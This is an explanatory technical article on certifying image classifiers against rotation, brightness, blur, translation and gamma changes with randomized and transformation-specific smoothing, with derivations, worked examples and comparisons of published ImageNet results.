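# Certified robust accuracy on ImageNet against rotation and other semantic attacks

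## What certified accuracy means and how randomized smoothing proves it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat", from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and they can misclassify a picture after changes that would not mislead a person. Some of these changes are patterns of pixel noise too faint to see. Others are ordinary, such as a rotation of a few degrees, a slight blur or brighter light. Researchers call this second group semantic transformations. They leave the picture's content recognisable, and a few parameters, such as an angle or a brightness shift, describe each change completely.

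A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for one image at every point of an attack range, meaning the interval of parameters, such as rotation angles, that an attacker may choose from. Testing individual rotations cannot prove this because angles form a continuum. Even if the classifier answers correctly at a thousand angles, the angles in between remain untested.

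*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against any rotation within ±30°. The paper describes its method as the first to reach nontrivial certified accuracy on ImageNet against semantic transformations. The classifier gets some of the other 69.6% wrong even without rotation and others wrong at some angle within the range. It may classify the rest correctly at every angle, although the method could not certify them.

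Three datasets recur in this field. ImageNet in its usual benchmark form has 1,000 classes, 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers commonly use the validation images as the test set, as *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) does. The images vary in size, so researchers commonly resize and crop them to 224×224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and images of 32×32 pixels. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels (*Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*, 2025). Each pixel has three colour values, so a cropped ImageNet image is a list of 150,528 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072.

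### Three accuracies and their order

Benign accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. The undefended ImageNet network that Li and colleagues used for comparison had a benign accuracy of 74.4%.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the attacker may make. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a large network. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the problem computationally intractable in general, even in the simple case of bounded pixel changes. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

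Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the attacks that someone tried. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a truly robust image survives every attack, while an image that survived these attacks may fail under a stronger one. Stronger attacks therefore lower the figure towards the true value.

From below, they prove. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof covers the whole attack range. Every such image is truly robust, so this share cannot exceed the true one. It can fall short, because a method may fail to find a proof for an image that is safe. For one classifier, one set of images and one attack range, then:

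certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical accuracy

For the rotation result, the certified accuracy is 30.4% and the same classifier's accuracy under the attacks that Li and colleagues ran is 37.8%, so the true robust accuracy on their test images lies between the two. The gap can be much wider. In a text-classification experiment, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) could only place the robust accuracy of one ordinarily trained model between 0%, from certificates, and about 50%, from attacks. Comparing the two figures also helps check the proofs, because a certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack would reveal an error. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) ran AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, against its certified classifier and found the empirical accuracy above the certified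 accuracy at every attack strength.

Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that empirical and certified accuracy fail in different ways. An empirical accuracy of 37.8% already allows for failures, so one more successful attack does not refute it. A certificate applies to a specific image, so a single counterexample within the certified range disproves it.

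Certified accuracy also requires the answer to be correct, because a certificate by itself proves only that the answer stays constant. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so every image gets a worthless certificate. Such a classifier would have a certified accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 evenly balanced classes. Researchers can discard certificates for wrong answers in a benchmark because they know the true labels. A deployed system does not have those labels, and Cullen and colleagues stress that an image already altered by an attacker can also receive a certificate.

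### Why a rotation escapes certificates for small pixel changes

Most work on certification concerns small changes to pixel values. These changes are usually measured by the ℓ2 distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one colour value over its full range, or 1,000 of them by about 3% of that range each.

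Semantic transformations move an image much further, because they change nearly all its values at once. Raising every colour value of a 224×224 picture by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, though a viewer would hardly notice the change. If a rotation changes the values by 0.1 in the root-mean-square sense, the distance is about 39, even though the rotated car is still a car. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) made this point about small rotations and shifts in general. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted the entire CIFAR-10 test set, and found that every altered image exceeded the limits researchers usually set for pixel attacks.

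An attacker who rotates an image chooses only one number, the angle, while an attacker who edits pixels chooses 150,528. The rotated images therefore form a thin curve through the space of all images. Certifying a ball around the original image large enough to contain that curve would be infeasible, and also wasteful, since almost nothing in the ball is a rotation of the image. Li and colleagues instead certify many closely spaced points along the curve and use ℓ2 certificates to cover the short gaps between them.

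### Randomized smoothing, step by step

The ℓ2 method is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved its guarantee in the form that later work uses. The method builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. Given a picture, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to predict when random noise is added to the picture. The noise added to each colour value is drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may remain as fragile as before.

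Endless copies are not available, so Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote from a sample. Their procedure for one image runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image and let the base classifier label them. The most frequent label becomes the candidate class.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. The copies have to be new, because the candidate owes its place partly to luck in the first batch, and counting that batch again would flatter it.
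3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound *p* on the candidate's true share of the vote. The calculation is the textbook one for a proportion, and it gives a value above the true share with a probability of at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001.
4. If *p* is above one half, return the candidate together with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below *z*. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the matching *z*, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. The radius is therefore zero when the winning class has half the vote, and it grows as the vote approaches unanimity.

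With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.95, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645, or about 0.82. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every altered image whose ℓ2 distance from the original is below 0.82.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuition for why a vote over random noise can guarantee robustness to deliberate attacks. A small change to a picture can flip the base classifier's answer. The smoothed classifier is more stable because its answer depends on a whole distribution of noisy copies, and the distributions before and after a small change mostly overlap.

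The proof makes this exact by looking for the worst base classifier possible. Suppose we know only that the base classifier names the candidate on at least a share *p* of the cloud. The attacker then shifts the cloud by some change δ of length ‖δ‖. Among all classifiers consistent with *p*, which one loses the most votes? Cohen and colleagues show, by an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, that it is one which cuts the space of images in two with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier the candidate's share after the shift is

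Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The worst-case vote share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), so σΦ⁻¹(*p*) is the certified radius. In the worked example, a shift of 0.5 could at worst cut the vote from 95% to 74%. A shift of 0.82 could cut it to 50%, so the guarantee covers only smaller shifts.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the method works for networks of any size or design. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from the vote share alone, because beyond it some classifier with the same vote share would change its answer. A real network may not behave like that worst case, so an image may well be safe past its certified radius. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the network.

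To be useful, smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognise pictures under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A larger σ increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also hides more of the picture, which lowers *p* and leads to fewer correct answers. Every certified accuracy from smoothing therefore depends on the choice of σ.

A deployed system also has to estimate the vote, often from far fewer copies than the certificate used. An attacker who changes the picture by almost the full certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. The true majority does not change, but the system may be unable to confirm it, in which case it abstains.

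### The sampling ceiling

The number of samples, *n*, caps the certified radius. Even if all *n* noisy copies receive the same label, the true share *q* of noisy copies that would receive it might be slightly below 1. A unanimous vote has probability *q*ⁿ, so the procedure can rule out only values of *q* for which *q*ⁿ < α. The highest lower bound on *q* it can report is therefore α^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this gives 0.001^(0.00001), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that value is about 3.81, so no image can receive a radius above roughly 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. This limit rises very slowly with more samples. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million.

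Smaller samples loosen the confidence bound, so they also shrink the certified radius of images whose radius is well below the ceiling. The values below follow from the same formulas, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Radius when 95% of the votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.81 |

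The last entry is 0.81 and not 0.82 because a count of 95% supports a lower bound slightly under 0.95. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 hardly changes the radius of such an image, although it takes ten times as much computation. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples suffice with minimal loss. That is plausible for averages over many images at small radii, but the first row of the table shows a considerable loss for an individual image.

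*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) shapes the noise to follow the variation among similar images, then applies the procedure and radius formula of Cohen and colleagues. With 100 noisy copies per certificate and α = 0.001, the ceiling on the radius is 1.5σ in the paper's rescaled coordinates.

The ceiling also means that plain smoothing can't cover a large rotation directly. A distance of 39 would require σ above 10, and noise that strong would erase the picture, because pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

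### Probabilistic and deterministic certificates

A smoothing certificate can be wrong because the vote count depends on random draws. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, distinguishes deterministic from probabilistic methods by what they do when a successful attack exists. A deterministic method always declines to certify, while a probabilistic method declines with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.001, the chance of wrongly certifying such an image is at most 0.1% per run. The randomness comes from the noise the certifier draws, which an attacker can't influence.

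The error this allows is small compared with the other errors. With α = 0.001, on average at most half an image in a test set of 500 gets a false certificate, which is 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

Deterministic certificates mostly come from bound propagation, which takes limits on the input values and computes, layer by layer, the limits on the network's outputs. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses this method for rotation and scaling. It lists two advantages over smoothing: the analysis is always correct, and the certified network needs no extra computation when it runs, whereas a smoothed classifier must label many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. But Cullen and colleagues note that bound propagation restricts the network's design and needs time and memory that grow with the network's size. These drawbacks are the main reason smoothing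 dominates on ImageNet.

Both kinds of method can fail to certify an image that is safe. A missing certificate is not evidence of a successful attack.

### What 500 test images can establish

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, so certifying all 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days. They certified 500 instead, and that number became a convention. Li and colleagues also used 500 for the rotation result, and *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) still used 500 each from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Some papers use a different number. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) certified 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

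On 500 images, 30.4% is 152 images, and a different random sample of 500 would have given a somewhat different count. The standard error of a share *s* measured on *m* images is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*), here √(0.304 × 0.696/500), or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about ±4 points, so the classifier's certified accuracy on all of ImageNet's validation images probably lies between 26% and 34%.

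For a certified accuracy near 30%, the margin of error is about ±3 points with 1,000 images and ±9 with the 100 test images that Niazi and colleagues use for their main results. If two methods score near 30% on separate samples of 500, a difference of less than about 6 points could be chance. The margin is usually smaller when both methods are tested on the same 500 images, because they share the same easy and hard cases.

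## Certifying brightness, contrast, blur and translation

The attacker chooses only a parameter, such as the amount of brightening, so Li and colleagues add noise to that parameter instead of to the pixels. Their smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image brightened or darkened by random amounts.

The pixel-space distance between the images then no longer matters. Raising every colour value by 0.4 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 155, but the shift is only one standard deviation of brightness noise with σ = 0.4.

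### Resolvable and additive transformations

The notation φ(*x*, α) means the image *x* after a transformation with parameter α. The smoothed classifier transforms its input with random parameters ε and takes a vote over the base classifier's labels for the resulting copies. For a clean image, these copies are φ(*x*, ε). If the attacker submits φ(*x*, α) instead, the copies have been transformed twice and are φ(φ(*x*, α), ε). A certificate has to relate the vote on the attacked image to the vote on the clean one.

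The connection is easy when two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if, for every α, there is a function γ_α with

φ(φ(*x*, α), β) = φ(*x*, γ_α(β)) for all images *x* and parameters β.

The function γ_α maps β to the single parameter that has the same effect as α followed by β. It has to be smooth and one-to-one, with a Jacobian that never vanishes, so that the noise still has a density after passing through it. If γ_α(β) is α + β, the transformation is additive. Brightness is additive, since adding 0.1 to every colour value and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Rotation on a pixel grid is not even resolvable, because two rotations of 15° resample the pixels twice and produce a slightly different picture from one rotation of 30°.

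With a resolvable transformation, the attack changes only the distribution of the noise. The base classifier still labels altered copies of the original image, but their parameters are distributed as γ_α(ε) instead of ε. For an additive transformation, this is the distribution of ε shifted by α.

### The general theorem

Let *f*₀ be the density of the noise before the attack and *f*₁ its density afterwards. Suppose class A gets at least a share *p*_A of the vote on the clean image, and every other class gets at most *p*_B. We want to know how much of its share A can lose when the noise density changes from *f*₀ to *f*₁.

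As in the proof for pixel noise, the answer comes from the worst possible base classifier. It names A at the parameters that become rarest under attack, where the ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ is smallest, until those parameters have a total probability of *p*_A under *f*₀. Let ξ(*p*_A) be the probability of the same parameters under *f*₁. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no base classifier with that initial vote share can leave A with less than ξ(*p*_A). The same argument shows that no other class can rise above 1 − ξ(1 − *p*_B). The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its answer whenever

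ξ(*p*_A) + ξ(1 − *p*_B) > 1.

If all votes against A might go to a single rival, *p*_B is 1 − *p*_A, and the condition becomes ξ(*p*_A) > ½. For an additive transformation with Gaussian noise, ξ(*p*) equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − |α|/σ). This is Cohen and colleagues' formula with the attacker's parameter in place of the pixel distance. The certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A), but it now measures the change in brightness or the number of pixels the image moves.

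Brightness is the simplest case. With σ = 0.4, certifying every change within ±0.4 requires Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) to exceed 1, so A must receive more than 84.1% of the vote.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, for two epochs on images altered by random noise, then tested it on 500 ImageNet images. They used 100,000 copies of each test image, altered by the same kind of noise, and set α = 0.001 for the confidence bound. The last row of the table combines all four transformations.

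| Transformation | Attack range | Benign accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 72.2% | 61.4% |
| Gaussian blur | squared kernel radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 73.0% | 50.0% |
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | squared kernel radius up to 10, shift up to 10 pixels, contrast and brightness ±20% each | 61.6% | 32.8% |

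The brightness result is close to the best this classifier could achieve, because 97% of the images it labels correctly also receive a certificate. Brightness attacks of the same size reduce an undefended network's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%.

The fine-tuning is essential. For the combined attack, Li and colleagues also smoothed an undefended network and one trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training image, and both had a certified accuracy of 0.0%.

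Certified accuracy declines slowly just past most of these ranges. It is still 69.6% for brightness changes of up to ±50%, 48.8% for blur with a squared radius of up to 44, and 46.8% for shifts of up to 110 pixels. It is more sensitive to contrast, falling from 61.4% to 45.0% when the contrast range widens from ±40% to ±50% and brightness is still limited to ±40%.

### Translation, and a worked example of the sampling limit

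The translation attack shifts the image by a whole number of pixels horizontally (Δx) and vertically (Δy), with √(Δx² + Δy²) at most 100, almost half the image's width. Reflection padding fills the empty strip with a mirror image of the pixels beside it. The smoothed classifier draws its own horizontal and vertical shifts from a Gaussian distribution and rounds them to whole pixels.

The choice of σ decides whether any certificate is possible, because the sampling ceiling for 100,000 copies is about 3.8σ.

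- With σ = 20 pixels, the limit is 3.8 × 20 = 76 pixels. No image can receive a certificate for 100 pixels, and the certified accuracy is 0.0%.
- With σ = 30 pixels, the limit is 3.8 × 30 = 114 pixels, and the certified accuracy is 50.0%.

The classifier with σ = 20 recognises unaltered images almost as well, with a benign accuracy of 70.0%. Its certified robust accuracy is zero only because of the number of samples.

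At σ = 30 the limit still affects the result, because certifying a radius of 100 pixels requires 99.96% of the vote. At σ = 40 it requires 99.4%. For that setting, Li and colleagues report a benign accuracy of 70.0% and a certified accuracy of 55.4%, which is higher than the 50.0% they give as their main result.

Li and colleagues treat translation with reflection padding as additive, but ordinary mirror padding discards the pixels that leave the frame. Moving a picture 30 pixels right and then 30 pixels left therefore does not restore its right-hand edge. The additive rule would hold exactly if pixels leaving on one side came back on the other, but with mirror padding it holds only approximately near the edges, and the proof doesn't account for the difference.

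Translation can also be certified without such a rule. About 31,400 whole-pixel shifts lie within 100 pixels, so a computer can try them all. VeriVis, a verification tool that Kexin Pei and colleagues published in 2017, works this way. Li and colleagues applied the same enumeration to their own trained model and obtained a certified robust accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 50.0% from smoothing.

The 43.2% and 50.0% probably describe different classifiers, because trying every shift gives the exact robust accuracy, which cannot be lower than a valid certified accuracy for the same classifier. The 43.2% is presumably for the base classifier, which labels each picture once, and the 50.0% for the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote. Trying every shift still has advantages, since it gives a deterministic certificate, works with any padding, and runs the network fewer times than smoothing, which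 runs it on 100,000 copies.

### Gaussian blur and the choice of noise

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve. Li and colleagues use the curve's squared radius (its variance) as the parameter. Two blurs in a row are equivalent to one blur whose squared radius is the sum of the two, so the transformation is additive. A squared radius of 36 means a standard deviation of 6 pixels.

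Blur can only increase. A negative squared radius has no meaning, so the noise must be positive too, and an exponential distribution suits this case. If its mean is *m*, the certified squared radius is

−*m* ln(2 − 2*p*_A).

This is because an attack that adds blur α removes every copy with less blur than α from the vote. With the worst-case base classifier, all of those copies were votes for A, and every vote against A came from a blurrier copy. A therefore needs more than half of the votes from copies with blur above α. With *m* = 10, only 2.7% of the copies have a squared radius above 36, so a certificate up to 36 requires A to have 98.6% of the whole vote.

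Li and colleagues derived the certified radius for several noise distributions. The values below follow from their formulas when every distribution has variance 1.

| Noise | 70% of the vote | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 0.52 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace | 0.36 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Folded Gaussian (positive values only) | 0.60 | 1.61 | 3.15 | 4.34 |
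| Exponential (positive values only) | 0.51 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |

Exponential noise gives the largest certified radius when the top class wins more than about 90% of the vote. Below that, other distributions do as well or better. This comparison assumes that the top class wins the same share of the vote under each kind of noise, which may not be true. Li and colleagues tested this by certifying blur with exponential, uniform and folded Gaussian noise of equal variance. Exponential noise had the highest average certified radius on all three datasets, including ImageNet.

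For blur, the mean of the exponential noise matters as much as σ does for translation. Certified accuracy at a squared radius of 36 is 0.0% with a mean of 5, 51.6% with a mean of 10 and 48.4% with a mean of 20. The number of samples explains the zero for translation but not this one, since a unanimous vote with a mean of 5 would certify a squared radius of about 44. Training is a likelier cause. With a mean of 5, only about one copy in 1,300 has a squared radius above 36, so the base classifier is rarely trained on such strong blur, yet the certificate depends on it classifying most of those copies correctly.

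### Contrast and brightness together

Li and colleagues write the combined change as

φ(*x*, (*k*, *b*)) = e^*k* (*x* + *b*),

where *b* shifts the brightness and e^*k* multiplies the contrast. Suppose that the attacker applies (*k*, *b*) and the smoothed classifier then applies random values (*k*′, *b*′). Multiplying out gives

e^(*k*+*k*′) (*x* + *b* + e^(−*k*)*b*′).

Applying the attack (*k*, *b*) and then the noise (*k*′, *b*′) is equivalent to a single change with contrast parameter *k* + *k*′ and brightness parameter *b* + e^(−*k*)*b*′. The transformation is therefore resolvable, but it isn't additive, because the attacker's contrast change also rescales the brightness noise. If *k*′ and *b*′ are Gaussian with standard deviations σ and τ, the attack moves the mean of the noise to (*k*, *b*) and changes the standard deviation of its brightness part from τ to e^(−*k*)τ.

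Applying the general theorem directly to this change leads to expressions that have no usable closed form. Li and colleagues get round the problem with an intermediate distribution, which has the new spread but the old centre. They first bound the vote share *p̃* that A must keep when only the spread changes. For an attack that raises contrast (*k* > 0), the bound is

*p̃* = 2(1 − Φ(e^*k* Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*_A/2))).

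A similar formula covers *k* ≤ 0. What remains is a plain shift between two Gaussians of equal spread, so the familiar condition applies:

√((*k*/σ)² + (*b*/(e^(−*k*)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(*p̃*).

If an attacker raises contrast by 40% and sets *b* = 0.4, with σ = τ = 0.4 as in the ImageNet experiment, then e^*k* = 1.4, so *k* = 0.336 and the left-hand side is 1.63. The share *p̃* must therefore exceed 94.9%, which by the first step means *p*_A must exceed 96.3%. For the brightness change alone, *p*_A only had to exceed 84.1%. To cover a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness changes, it is enough to check the strongest brightness change at the two ends of the contrast range, using a slightly stricter version of the condition.

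The four transformations remain resolvable when applied in sequence. Li and colleagues use Gaussian noise for contrast, brightness and the two shifts, and exponential noise for blur. At the corner of the parameter range where contrast and brightness rise by 20%, the shift is 10 pixels and the squared blur radius is 10, their condition requires about 98% of the vote. Each change is mild, but their effects on the required share accumulate. Only 53% of correctly classified images receive a certificate, so certified accuracy falls to 32.8%.

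### Gamma correction and the problem of rounding

Gamma correction raises each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ. Values of γ below 1 brighten the picture and values above 1 darken it. Applying γ and then β gives the power γβ, so the parameters multiply instead of adding up. Taking logarithms would turn this into an additive transformation. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, instead draw γ directly from a Rayleigh distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers. They scale it so that its median is 1, the value that leaves the image unchanged. If A has a vote share of at least *p*, the certificate covers all γ between

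√(ln *p* / ln ½) and √(ln(1 − *p*) / ln ½).

For *p* = 0.9 this is the interval from 0.39 to 1.82, which allows more brightening (down to a power of 1/2.6) than darkening (up to a power of 1.8). On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko compared Rayleigh noise with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise on the logarithm of γ. Rayleigh noise gave the highest certified accuracy for small γ, but not for all γ. Once its median is fixed, it also has no σ to adjust, so the interval depends only on the vote share.

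On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 reached a certified accuracy of 63% for γ from 0.10 to 2.68. This is the widest range that can be certified with the 1,000 copies used in the experiment. A single misclassified copy would rule out certification at 2.68, so the 63% counts only images whose 1,000 copies were all classified correctly.

The original TSS method has no result for gamma correction, so the methods cannot be compared directly on it. But Muravev and Petiushko also raise an objection that applies to TSS. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels. If an attacker saves the altered picture in such a file, rounding destroys some information, and two changes in a row no longer exactly equal a single change. Brightness and contrast changes can also push colour values out of range. Adding 0.4 to a value of 0.8 gives 1.2, which a real file would clip to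 1. Li and colleagues suggest handling clipping by adding its limits as extra parameters, but their reported certified results do not include it.

To allow for rounding, Muravev and Petiushko smooth the classifier twice. They first use Gaussian pixel noise to make it robust to small ℓ2 changes, which is meant to absorb the rounding error, and then use gamma noise to cover the attack itself. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy without rounding is 81% for γ from 0.154 to 2.44. With rounding, it falls to between 13% and 20% even for the narrower range from 0.71 to 1.33, and is between 18% and 33% for γ from 0.86 to 1.15.

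Rounding itself causes only part of this drop. Each gamma copy needs its own set of noisy copies, which limited the experiment to 20 or 40 gamma copies per image. The bound on the rounding error also fails in up to 10% of cases, so the method subtracts about 11 percentage points from the vote share. An image then needs an almost unanimous vote to be certified for the range from 0.71 to 1.33. More computation and a tighter error bound would raise these figures, but the figures don't show by how much. Muravev and Petiushko give no ImageNet result with rounding.

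### General Lipschitz

TSS needs a new derivation for each combination of transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the derivation with a numerical procedure that works for any combination of resolvable transformations. The procedure bounds how fast the vote for A can fall as the attacker's parameter moves away from "no change", and adds up that bound along a path to the parameter of interest. A certificate holds if the vote must still be above one half at the end of the path.

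The bound again comes from the worst base classifier. The procedure draws random copies, computes how quickly each one's probability changes as the parameter moves, and sorts the copies by that rate. The worst classifier puts its votes on the copies at the top of the list. The procedure does this calculation once for each kind of transformation, not for each image, and it took between 3 and 200 seconds in the cases Korzh and colleagues timed. The bound is itself an estimate, however. Its numerical error shrinks with more samples, but is in addition to the error probability that α controls.

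Korzh and colleagues compared their method with TSS on 500 ImageNet images, using 1,000 copies of each. Li and colleagues published different TSS figures, using 100,000 copies of each image and their own networks, so the table gives both sets.

| Attack range in the comparison | General Lipschitz | TSS in the comparison | TSS as Li and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69% | 68% | 70.0% |
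| Contrast ×0.6 to ×1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% | 61.4% |
| Blur, parameter 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% | 51.6% (stronger blur) |
| Translation ±56 pixels each way | 49% | 28% | 50.0% (any shift up to 100 pixels) |
| Brightness ±0.2, translation ±56 pixels each way | 46% | 2% | no result |
| All four, narrow ranges | 20% | no result | 32.8% (wider ranges) |

For brightness, blur, and contrast with brightness, the compared methods differ by at most three points, which is too little to separate them on 500 images.

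The large lead on translation disappears when the comparison uses the published TSS result. A shift of 56 pixels in both directions has a length of 79 pixels, which is within the 100-pixel range for which TSS reports a certified robust accuracy of 50.0%. A tighter bound cannot explain the lead, because Korzh and colleagues arrive at the same formula as TSS for additive transformations with Gaussian noise. Differences in training or in how the range was measured are more likely explanations.

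The 46% for brightness with translation needs similar caution. Korzh and colleagues list noise of 30 pixels for the shifts and 0.4 for brightness. If these are standard deviations, the corner of the stated range is 2.7 standard deviations from the centre, but 1,000 unanimous votes certify only up to about 2.4. The formula could not certify any image at that corner, so the 46% probably covers a smaller set of shifts, perhaps those with a total length of up to 56 pixels.

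TSS is clearly ahead on the combination of all four transformations. It certifies 32.8% robust accuracy for shifts of up to 10 pixels and contrast and brightness changes of ±20%. General Lipschitz certifies 20% for shifts of up to 3 pixels, contrast changes of ±5% and brightness changes of ±10%.

Gamma correction follows the same pattern as translation. Korzh and colleagues report 66% certified accuracy for γ from 0.5 to 1 and for γ from 1 to 2. They give 61% and 54% for Muravev and Petiushko's method. But Muravev and Petiushko themselves report 63% for a range that contains both intervals, so the gap on either interval is at most three points.

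General Lipschitz has its clearest advantage on transformations for which the other methods have no formula. It certifies 62% of images against gamma correction from 0.8 to 1.4 combined with contrast changes from ×0.6 to ×2, but only 9% against contrast changes combined with translation. Korzh and colleagues explain that the noise in such combinations often hides so much of the image that the correct class gets less than half the vote, which makes a certificate impossible. The method also requires a resolvable transformation, so it does not apply to rotation or scaling.

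## Certifying rotation and scaling despite interpolation error

Adding noise to the brightness parameter can certify robustness to brightness changes because two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to a single one. Rotations of a digital image lack this property. The rotated image must fit the original pixel grid, and after a 15° rotation most of the new pixels fall between the old ones. Software fills them in by interpolation, usually bilinear, which maps each new pixel back to its position in the original image and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that position.

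Rotating an image twice by 15° does not give the same result as rotating it once by 30°, because the second rotation averages pixel values that the first has already averaged. For example, if a row of five pixels has the colour values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, shifting it half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting it another half pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

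Random rotations therefore cannot serve as the smoothing noise. Under attack, the vote is over images rotated twice, once by the attacker and once by the smoothing, and these may include none of the images that decided the vote on the clean input. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, identified this obstacle and tried to bound the interpolation error. Li and colleagues avoid random rotations and return to pixel noise.

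### Covering the range of angles with ℓ2 certificates

Write φ(*x*, α) for the image *x* rotated by α. For any two angles α and β,

φ(*x*, α) = φ(*x*, β) + [φ(*x*, α) − φ(*x*, β)].

This identity is trivial, but it expresses one rotation as another rotation plus a change to the pixels, and pixel changes can be certified. Li and colleagues call a transformation differentially resolvable if a resolvable transformation, such as adding a pixel pattern, can turn one of its outputs into another. This includes any transformation whose output pixels vary continuously with its parameter.

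The bracketed difference is far too large to certify if α and β are 30° apart, but small if they are a few hundredths of a degree apart. The certificate for one image therefore uses a grid of closely spaced angles.

1. Choose *N* evenly spaced angles from −30° to 30° and rotate the image to each of them.
2. Classify every rotated picture with a classifier smoothed by Gaussian pixel noise. It must return the correct class each time.
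3. Compute the certified ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*) at each grid angle. Call the smallest of these radii *R*.
4. Compute an upper bound on the largest ℓ2 distance between the image rotated by any angle in the range and the nearest grid picture.
5. Issue the certificate if this bound is below *R*.

Whatever angle the attacker picks, the rotated picture lies within the certified radius of some grid picture, so it gets the same answer as that grid picture. All the grid pictures get the same answer, which proves that every angle in the range does too. Li, Weber and colleagues point out in the slides *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification* that a moderate number of grid angles is enough, because the attacker chooses only the angle.

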